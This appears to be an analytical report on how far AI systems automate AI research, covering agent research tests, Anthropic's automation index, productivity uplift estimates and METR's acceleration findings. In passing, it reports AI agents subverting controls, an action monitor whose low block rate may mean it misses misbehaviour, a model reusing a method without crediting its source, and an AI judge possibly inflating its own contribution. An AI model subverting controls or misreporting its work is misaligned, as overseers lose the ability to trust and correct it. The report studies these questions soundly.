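The agents handled the engineering better than the collaborators had expected. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in mainly to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about their expectations had thought the agents would get stuck on errors.

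The agents showed poor judgment about the research. Their initial hypotheses were close to the authors' own, but the agents rejected them after small experiments that couldn't settle the question. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. When the agents' own AI reviewer repeatedly told them that their drafts weren't good enough, they narrowed their claims and added caveats but never fundamentally changed their approach. Both finished with more than half of their budget for AI computation unspent.

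Unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test, these agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. That makes the agents' papers more trustworthy, but the papers still didn't answer the questions.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Two papers are also a very small sample. But the scores were so low that a little bias could hardly have changed the outcome. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and found nearly all the same failures.

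The work in this test is close to what OpenAI wants an automated researcher to do by March 2028, which is to take a broad question and work out how to answer it. The agents did well at the parts an intern could do, but badly at most of the parts that require a researcher.

### Why TasteVal and Epoch AI's test point in different directions

In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn reported that an AI had beaten human experts at choosing experiments, and Epoch AI concluded that AI was far from automating AI R&D. The designs of the tests explain most of the difference:

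| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's test | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Improve a score by any permitted method | Improve a score with a new method | Answer a research question |
| Chip time | 40 hours | 3,000 hours | Hundreds of hours |
| Human standard | The best of at least two experts under the same limits | A published invention | A paper good enough for a leading conference |
| Main models | 20 models, up to Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
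| Best result | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency | 15% of the invention's gain | 2 out of 6 |

Part of the gap comes from the models' ages. Opus 5.5 is newer than Sol and Fable 5, and a few months make a large difference if TasteVal's multiplier doubles every three months. But age can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, which made it nearly as efficient as the best experts at choosing experiments for a set problem, yet it failed both of Kirgis and colleagues' research projects.

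The human standards were also very different. At the hourly rate Jaffe and Sherburn used, an expert's attempt at a TasteVal problem amounts to at most about 75 hours of paid work. Epoch AI chose SDPO, a successful human invention, after it had been published, and many research projects produce nothing as good. Epoch AI compared the agents with the finished method, not with people given the same task and 3,000 hours of chip time, so its result doesn't measure how a typical researcher would have done. The models were still far from matching a good human invention.

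Time limits seem to matter less than how soon an agent learns whether its idea works. A TasteVal run can last five days, almost as long as Kirgis and colleagues' projects, but scoring a result usually takes less than ten minutes, so the agent can correct itself many times. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' projects had to decide for themselves what would count as good evidence, and they did so badly. TasteVal's multipliers fell when models could no longer see their scores, which fits this explanation.

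Results also depend on the kind of goal. Models could do well on TasteVal by combining known methods, but Epoch AI counted only new methods. A model that is very good at finding the right combination can therefore excel on TasteVal and fail Epoch AI's test.

Epoch AI's results for newer models are harder to interpret because GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had apparently learned about SDPO in training, so they didn't have to invent it. Owen and Bye report that neither model matched SDPO's performance. Astra did best by building on a partial version of SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Knowing about SDPO wasn't enough, because the models also had to make it work and judge whether early failures were a reason to stop. TasteVal tests these skills less, because a separate coding agent does the building and the problems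 are small enough for one chip.

### Tests of the newest models

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September 2026, before its release, and thought it was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this mainly on the model's strong performance on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun and on information from Anthropic. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI R&D, but was uncertain. If METR is right, Mythos 5.2 is not a superhuman AI researcher. Anthropic was able to review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

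Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested the successors of both and four other models, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't build frontier models, so this is only indirect evidence about the milestones. Still, planning a research project requires some of the judgment that Opus 4.8 lacked in Kirgis and colleagues' test.

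Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra might do better than Opus 4.8 on an open research question, but the next results may not show whether they do. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, all of which already have successors. Epoch AI also plans to repeat its test. To test the newest models fairly, it will need an invention too recent for them to have learned about in training.

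## How much of the research inside AI companies is already done by AI?

Company records show how much work people actually hand over to AI, which tests under fixed conditions don't measure. Anthropic estimated that in August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work and did large parts of most of the rest, but completed none of it fully autonomously. The effect on researchers' output is much less certain. One careful estimate puts the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic at about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026, but reasonable changes to its assumptions bring it below 2.

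### When does AI "lead" a task?

Anthropic used the same scale that Epoch AI used to rate research tasks, with levels from AL0 to AL5. AI "collaborates" at AL3, "leads" at AL4, and works fully autonomously at AL5.

Anthropic illustrated AL4 with a data pipeline that fails overnight, as reported by 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*. An engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, and deals with any new problems that come up. It then reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation. The engineer supervises, checks the work and makes the final decision.

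By Epoch AI's definitions, the same repair would count as AL3 if the engineer directed it closely, for instance by telling Claude which logs to search, deciding what had gone wrong and asking for a particular fix. Claude might write every line of code in both cases. At AL5, Claude would find the failure, repair it and put the pipeline back into service on its own.

Full automation of AI research would require AL5 on every task that still needed doing. OpenAI's definition of an intern sets no limit on human help, so it is compatible with either AL3 or AL4.

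### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led less than 1% of the work Anthropic measured in February and about 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

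The percentage depends on how much weight each category gets. If AI leads three of a company's ten categories of work, its share is 30% when every category counts equally, but only 5% when categories are weighted by the staff time they used to take and those three took a twentieth of it. 吕 reports the 26% without the weights, so readers can't safely take it to mean a quarter of researchers' hours.

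The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters even more. Anthropic acknowledged that it is subjective, and about two-thirds of the work was at AL3 in August. If a different judge moved a quarter of that work up a level, Claude's share would rise from 26% to about 42%. The boundary may also explain some of the jump since February. If many tasks were just below AL4, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all across at about the same time, so Claude's contribution may have grown by much less than 26-fold.

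Claude's ratings of its own work could also be wrong. It could favor its own contribution, or make honest mistakes because it relies on written records. Agents leave detailed logs, whereas a researcher who spends an afternoon thinking about a strange result may leave almost no record. Anthropic could check the ratings by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, suggests that outsiders or another company's model should check the judge, and that companies would need a common method before anyone could compare them.

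Even an accurate index would leave uplift unclear. Suppose the percentages do represent shares of the time that work used to take, and that people now need a tenth of the old time for AL4 work, half for AL3 work and all of it for the remaining 10%. They would need about 45% of the old time overall, an uplift of 2.2. If AL3 work still took 70% of the old time, the uplift would be only 1.7. In both cases, people would spend most of their remaining time on AL3 work, so how much AI helps them there matters more than the widely reported 26%.

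*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were running for six hours for every hour that employees worked. OpenAI's ratio that month was about three to one. Neither ratio measures output, and the two are hard to compare because OpenAI's covered only its research organization and the companies may count agent time differently.

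The same study found that people were running short of attention. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools to keep track of agents and spend time monitoring them, work that hardly existed before. Junior positions also make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than they used to, and its hiring managers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment. This may be because agents do much of the work once given to junior staff, but the hiring changes could have other causes.

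### More than 80% of the code, and eight times as much of it

Anthropic had published figures on code in June, before the index was introduced in September. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company's coding agent, Claude Code, became available in February 2025. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code that never reaches production.

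Other companies have reported large shares too. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that the company's models were writing or co-writing a similar percentage of its code, though "co-writing" could include code that a person mostly wrote. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has reported that AI generated half of Google's new code, according to Chan and colleagues.

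A high share of AI-written code doesn't imply a large gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a guess that engineers might be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. The share also doesn't measure how much code is written in total. If AI wrote 80% of the code and the total stayed the same, engineers would have saved some typing and perhaps spent the time on review.

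At Anthropic, merged code per person was steady from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. It reached 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic described the eightfold increase as applying to the typical engineer, but Kwa notes that it is an average over contributors, so a few people running many agents could account for much of it.

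The two figures together suggest that Claude's share of the code is higher than 80%. If output is eight times the old level and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times what an engineer used to write. People who have largely stopped writing code by hand are unlikely to be writing more of it than before. Anthropic says that its method misses some of Claude's code, and that the other 20% includes files that other software generated.

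Anthropic considers the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of labor, because it would not have assigned anyone to the job.

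### From code to researcher uplift

Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research as a whole. His simplest model, described earlier, gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. That model also assumes that AI helps only with code and that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

The simple model fixes how easily code can replace other kinds of work, such as thinking through a problem or discussing results. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code is worthless without more of the other work, like a left shoe without a right one, and at high values one can largely replace the other. Kwa varied the elasticity and calculated what else would have to be true for code output to rise eightfold:

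| Elasticity of substitution | Code per hour of coding, compared with before | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simple model) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift hardly changes between rows, even though they describe very different workplaces. At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so they could have produced eight times the code only if each hour of coding had become 23 times as productive. That would have freed a lot of time for other work. At an elasticity of 3, researchers do almost nothing but code, so a much smaller gain per hour is enough. Kwa thinks elasticities below 0.5 are implausible because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than a few percent of their time coding.

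The close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the opposing effects almost cancel when output has grown about 7.4-fold, and Anthropic's figure happened to be near that. The result is also much more sensitive to the share of researchers' time that coding originally took, which Kwa held constant at half. If that share was 30%, the simple model gives an uplift of 1.9, and if it was 70%, the uplift is 4.3. Kwa says he is quite uncertain about this share and that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

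He then accounted for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. An agent can produce a chart in minutes, but people still carefully review a change to a major training run. With plausible proportions of each kind of code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

The hardest question is whether a line of code still accomplishes as much as it used to, since AI may take more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial of software developers, ten people completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was about 1.8 times as long when they could use AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, the company's real output grew 4.4-fold and the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08.

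Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code by late 2025, yet output per person more than tripled over the next two quarters. For longer code to explain that, the newer models would have to be far wordier than earlier ones, and he has not heard that they are.

Researchers may also be writing code they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies among a project's tasks, and a complete second version of a project's statistics, written for a single sanity check. People may also enjoy working with agents and do more of it than is good for their research. Some of Anthropic's merged code presumably goes into products for customers, which can be valuable to the company without advancing AI research.

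Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone was about 2.5. He emphasized that this was his own opinion and that others at METR disagreed. One of them, Nate Rush, found an uplift of 2 plausible but thought Kwa had inferred too much from a single measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in output is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's simple formula would convert that to an uplift of only 1.6.

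In Kwa's simple model, corrections that halve the eightfold increase are enough to bring the uplift below 2, although he thought it would take very large ones. If the code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and a third of it is worthless, the uplift is 1.9. His reply, a good one, is that AI probably helps with other work too. If it makes that work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift rises to about 2.2. The public data therefore suggest an uplift of around 2 or somewhat more, but 1.6 or 3 is also possible. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how its researchers divide their time and having someone judge a sample of old and new code.

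### Why self-reports need checking

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR's research had found that developers are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

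That research began in early 2025, when METR took tasks that open-source software developers were working on and randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. The developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20%, but by Kwa's summary it had slowed them down by about 20% on average, partly because some had little experience with AI. The tools were also far weaker than those of 2026. The slowdown is therefore almost no evidence of how AI affects researchers at Anthropic today. The developers' misjudgment is more relevant, because better tools don't necessarily make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without them.

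The developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.2 divided by 0.8). If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7, close to Kwa's estimate. But nobody knows whether their error is similar. They are used to working with agents, which should make their estimates more accurate, but many haven't worked without AI for months and may no longer remember how long tasks took without it.

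METR had trouble finding people willing to work without AI for its 2026 follow-up, so it considered the result, the coding uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 mentioned earlier, too low. A trial is most reliable when participants don't care much which group they end up in, so trials of this kind get harder to run as AI gets more useful. METR also surveyed a broad range of engineers and researchers, who put their own uplift at about 2 on average.

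Wilmers and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by following the same Anthropic employees over time. The employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, which can't be explained by more productive people adopting AI first. But they may have adopted the tools when they had a lot of routine work to do, or the added output may have been worth less than their earlier output.

Self-reports can also be hard to reconcile with a company's other claims. Anthropic wrote that doubling its overall progress through higher productivity would take about ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that ten times a fourfold gain would mean employees working 40 times as fast, which would surely make progress much more than twice as fast. The most likely explanation is that the people who answered meant something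 weaker by "four times as much output" than working four times as fast at everything.

### What companies could measure, and what they publish

Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 that companies track several measures together, because every measure has flaws. They wanted to know how far automation has gone and how it affects safety. Automation could speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, since safety is harder to measure. It could also widen what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much it gets. This could happen if agents produce more work to review and companies keep fewer researchers to review it.

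Companies have since published figures related to many of the proposed metrics:

| Proposed metric | Closest published figures |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on AI R&D tasks | Anthropic's results for speeding up training code |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Anthropic's March 2026 poll |
| How researchers spend their time | Agent hours per human hour at Anthropic and OpenAI, which cover only the agents' time |
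| Looking back at how well oversight worked | Anthropic's finding that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents |
| Incidents in which AI subverts controls | OpenAI's account of its summer 2026 incidents, and the share of agent actions that Anthropic blocks |
| Number of researchers | Anthropic's figures on the changing mix of jobs it hires for |
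| How compute is divided | The share of Anthropic's R&D compute that goes to safety |
| Share of R&D spending on capital instead of labor | OpenAI's spending on AI computation per researcher, which is only one part of the total |

Few of these measurements match the metrics that were proposed. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, which, unlike counting agent hours, would help settle the argument over Kwa's estimate. They also propose randomized trials comparing people with and without AI, a record of when companies use AI for high-stakes decisions, and lists of what AI systems have permission to do. Anthropic's September measurements included none of these last three.

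The September measurements did cover oversight and compute. Around 30,000 agents were active at any time on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform. A monitoring system checked every action before an agent took it. In August, it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about 0.002% of the actions, or over 20,000. A second system checked transcripts afterward and flagged about 100,000 per week, and people reviewed roughly the 50 most serious. The low rate of blocking could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. 박 notes that outsiders could tell which only if they knew how often the monitor catches misbehavior that someone has planted or already identified.

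In one week of July, 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute went to safety research. Among AI-led work, the share was 12%. Anthropic warned that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models, so the 6% figure doesn't show that safety gets only 6% of the company's effort. Repeated measurements would be more useful, because a falling share would be a warning sign even if nobody knew the right share.

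Chan and colleagues accept that some figures are too commercially sensitive to publish and suggest that companies could report them to governments in confidence, perhaps for release as industry-wide totals. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations about the same access as its own risk assessment teams and have them monitor figures like these. Access alone may not be enough, because METR found that much of the private Anthropic evidence it examined for its November assessment had several plausible interpretations.

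## How much faster does AI progress when AI does the research?

METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was the main reason. If so, AI must have sped up the company's researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. It is less clear whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research, because nobody knows how much a limited supply of chips would slow it down.

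### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, putting in roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

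Brinsa reports that the data included scores for models Anthropic had not released, though METR neither requested nor received access to those models. METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. A model can help with research long before customers get it, so a pace calculated from public releases can be wrong.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This was the evidence most directly about the research. The public version contains mostly benchmark results and METR's judgment.

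METR had already criticized Anthropic's evidence in public, which gives some reason to trust that judgment. But it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it objected to redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### A year that did the work of two

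The public estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. With other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

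A benchmark score shows how many problems a model solves, but not how hard they are. Suppose one model solves 60 problems out of 100 and its successor solves 80. If the extra 20 are much harder than the first 60, the successor is far more capable, but if they are only slightly harder, a small improvement was enough. An index therefore depends on an assumption about problem difficulty, which matters more as models approach full marks, as they increasingly do on Anthropic's benchmarks.

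Part of the rise could also be a single jump from a bigger model, since Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a larger class than the Opus models before them. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope afterward is also 1.63 times the earlier one. METR argued that a jump alone doesn't explain the rise, because the newer unreleased models stayed on the steeper trend. A jump combined with a steeper slope would still mean faster progress, but less of the speedup would be likely to continue.

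*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier calculation in one of the company's system cards. Mowshowitz was surprised that others had not expected this. Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations were that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

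METR's overall judgment of "around twice" therefore rests partly on evidence that outsiders cannot check, and not everyone on its team agreed with it. The public data alone support an acceleration, but are not enough to tell whether it is 1.5 times or 2.5 times. They also cover only well-specified tasks, the kind AI systems have done best on in tests.

### How much of it was AI?

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

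Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed to the current pace. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024 but showed a similar one in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement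 learning a year later.

This would also help explain METR's figure of 1.4. If other companies had already sped up by 2025, including their models raises the earlier pace and makes the later increase look smaller. Epoch AI likewise found that the 2024 acceleration coincided with several changes, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. That kind of setting had not been a focus of reinforcement learning.

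A one-time gain from a new training method would leave Anthropic improving at a faster but steady rate, whereas the rate should keep rising if AI is doing more and more of the research. A year of data is too little to tell the two explanations apart, and both could be true, since METR itself doubted that AI had started the acceleration. Pretraining offers a partial check because reinforcement learning comes after it.

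### A sharper break in pretraining loss

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity by exponentiating it. A model with a perplexity of 3 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely continuations.

In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' losses in Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki wanted AI developers to use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards, and thought these benefits outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

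*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the 13 models, which date back to GPT-3.5 in 2022 and which OpenAI tested on the same sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. At the new rate, it would take about half a year to reduce loss by as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 and early 2026.

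Better AI assistance could have contributed, but the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary cause in *gw's Shortform*: after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, OpenAI solved its problems, applied a backlog of mostly human research all at once and then made use of chips it had not been able to use well before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together.

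gw does not insist that this is true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out. That criticism seems fair. The stall would have made the earlier trend unusually flat, so a factor of seven exaggerates how much faster OpenAI's research is going. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool, but noted that it does not depend on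 reinforcement learning at all.

The opposite mismatch occurs at OpenAI in 2026, where loss breaks sharply from its trend but two broader measures of capability do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested an explanation in a research note of December 5, which is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes). A model can predict the next token much better than its predecessor but gain less from a long chain of reasoning, and its test scores would then rise less than its loss suggests. METR presented this as a hypothesis and had reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports.

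So the loss data don't confirm METR's estimate for Anthropic, because they come from a different company, measure something narrower and have a plausible explanation that involves little AI assistance. They do show that reinforcement learning is not the only part of AI development that sped up in 2026. Pachocki expects AI to help produce a burst of advances in pretraining methods as early as 2027.

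### From twofold progress to tenfold labor

If AI doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled research labor, because progress also depends on other things. Cotra works backward from the doubling in three steps.

Suppose better software (algorithms and training methods) supplies 60% of progress, more training compute supplies the other 40%, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. If the old pace of progress is 1, doubling it to 2 requires software to contribute 1.6 instead of 0.6, because compute still contributes 0.4. Software must therefore improve 2.67 times as fast (1.6 ÷ 0.6). The required software speedup would be 3 times if software supplied half of progress and 2.5 times if it supplied two-thirds, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

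Software research needs both labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes they are about equally important, so that software progress is proportional to labor^0.5 × compute^0.5. If experiment compute keeps growing as before, making software progress 2.67 times as fast takes 2.67², or about 7, times as much labor. Cotra widens this to between 4 and 9 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. The earlier figure of 3.5 was lower because it was for doubling software progress alone, and was calculated with Greenblatt's slightly higher exponent for labor.

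The last step accounts for diminishing returns. Researchers make the easier discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for this. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, but human staff and compute keep growing at the old rate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising to maintain the new pace.

For example, suppose research effort once had to grow by 50% a year to keep software improving steadily. At 2.67 times the old pace, each year uses up 2.67 years' worth of discoveries, so effort has to grow about 2.95-fold a year (1.5^2.67). Ordinary growth in staff and compute supplies a factor of 1.5. AI has to supply the remaining factor of about 2 through labor alone, so its uplift has to nearly quadruple within a year, from 7 at the start to about 10 after three months and 27 after twelve.

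Cotra estimates that Anthropic now needs an uplift of roughly 10, though it could be substantially more or less. She compares this to researchers living in a "time warp bubble" in which ten days pass for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because people on large teams get in each other's way and have to coordinate.

Anthropic's staff reported something close to this. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model sped up their own work about 12 times. Cotra considers the match surprisingly good, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The staff may have been thinking of the tasks they give to AI instead of their whole job, and people have overestimated AI's help before. Cotra's own range is also so wide that an average of 6 would have matched it.

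Kwa's estimate is harder to reconcile with hers. He put Anthropic's uplift from coding agents at about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026. Under Cotra's assumptions, software would then improve about 1.6 times as fast, and overall progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with work other than coding, and Anthropic had better models by October, but an increase from 2.5 to 10 in a few months would be remarkable.

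Tadepalli suggests that more compute could also close the gap, since a company has a strong incentive to give more chips to researchers who can test far more ideas. If Anthropic raised its experiment compute 2.67-fold beyond its old growth path, an uplift of 2.67, close to Kwa's figure, would be enough to double overall progress, before accounting for diminishing returns.

METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but if labor and experiment compute had grown together, labor would account for only about half of that. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50% once the added compute is counted, and concludes that this strengthens the case for regulations that restrict research compute. His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and he says it doesn't depend on the exact formula. METR is confident that training compute did not explain the acceleration, but experiment compute could still have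 contributed, since a company can give more chips to experiments without changing how it trains its main models. If Anthropic added those chips only because AI had made them more useful, though, AI was still an indirect cause.

### When software progress feeds on itself

People still directed Anthropic's research in October 2026. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully autonomously, although researchers described "signs of life". Once AI does all the research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and those researchers improve the algorithms further.

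Davidson and his Forethought colleague Daniel Eth use a single number, *r*, to describe whether this loop accelerates. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency adds enough AI labor to make the next doubling come sooner. If *r* is below 1, discoveries get harder faster than the labor supply grows, and progress slows.

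Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes six months, hardware is fixed and research effort rises in proportion to software. Each doubling then takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before:

| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 months | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 3 weeks | 2 years |

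Small differences in *r* therefore determine whether improvement is slow or explosive. The growth in the last row could not continue forever, because algorithms must eventually approach a limit of efficiency, but a thousandfold gain could come well before that.

Acceleration alone is not evidence that *r* exceeds 1. Anthropic's rate of progress could double because AI took over more of the work, even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026) discusses a model that separates how AI accelerates AI R&D from whether feedback could make that acceleration self-sustaining.

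### Could a shortage of chips stop it?

The table assumes that research effort grows as fast as AI labor. If experiments matter as much as labor and the compute for them is fixed, doubling the labor multiplies research effort by only 1.41 (2^0.5). Progress would then accelerate only if *r* exceeded 2, or about 1.8 with Greenblatt's exponents. Many feedback loops that accelerate under the table's assumption would instead slow down.

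One reply is that better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments of the same kind on the same hardware. If a model that used to need 100 chips now needs 50, the laboratory can run twice as many. Total effort then doubles along with software, and the condition is again *r* above 1. But this works only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the latest models, and those models use all the compute available, more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of useful experiments.

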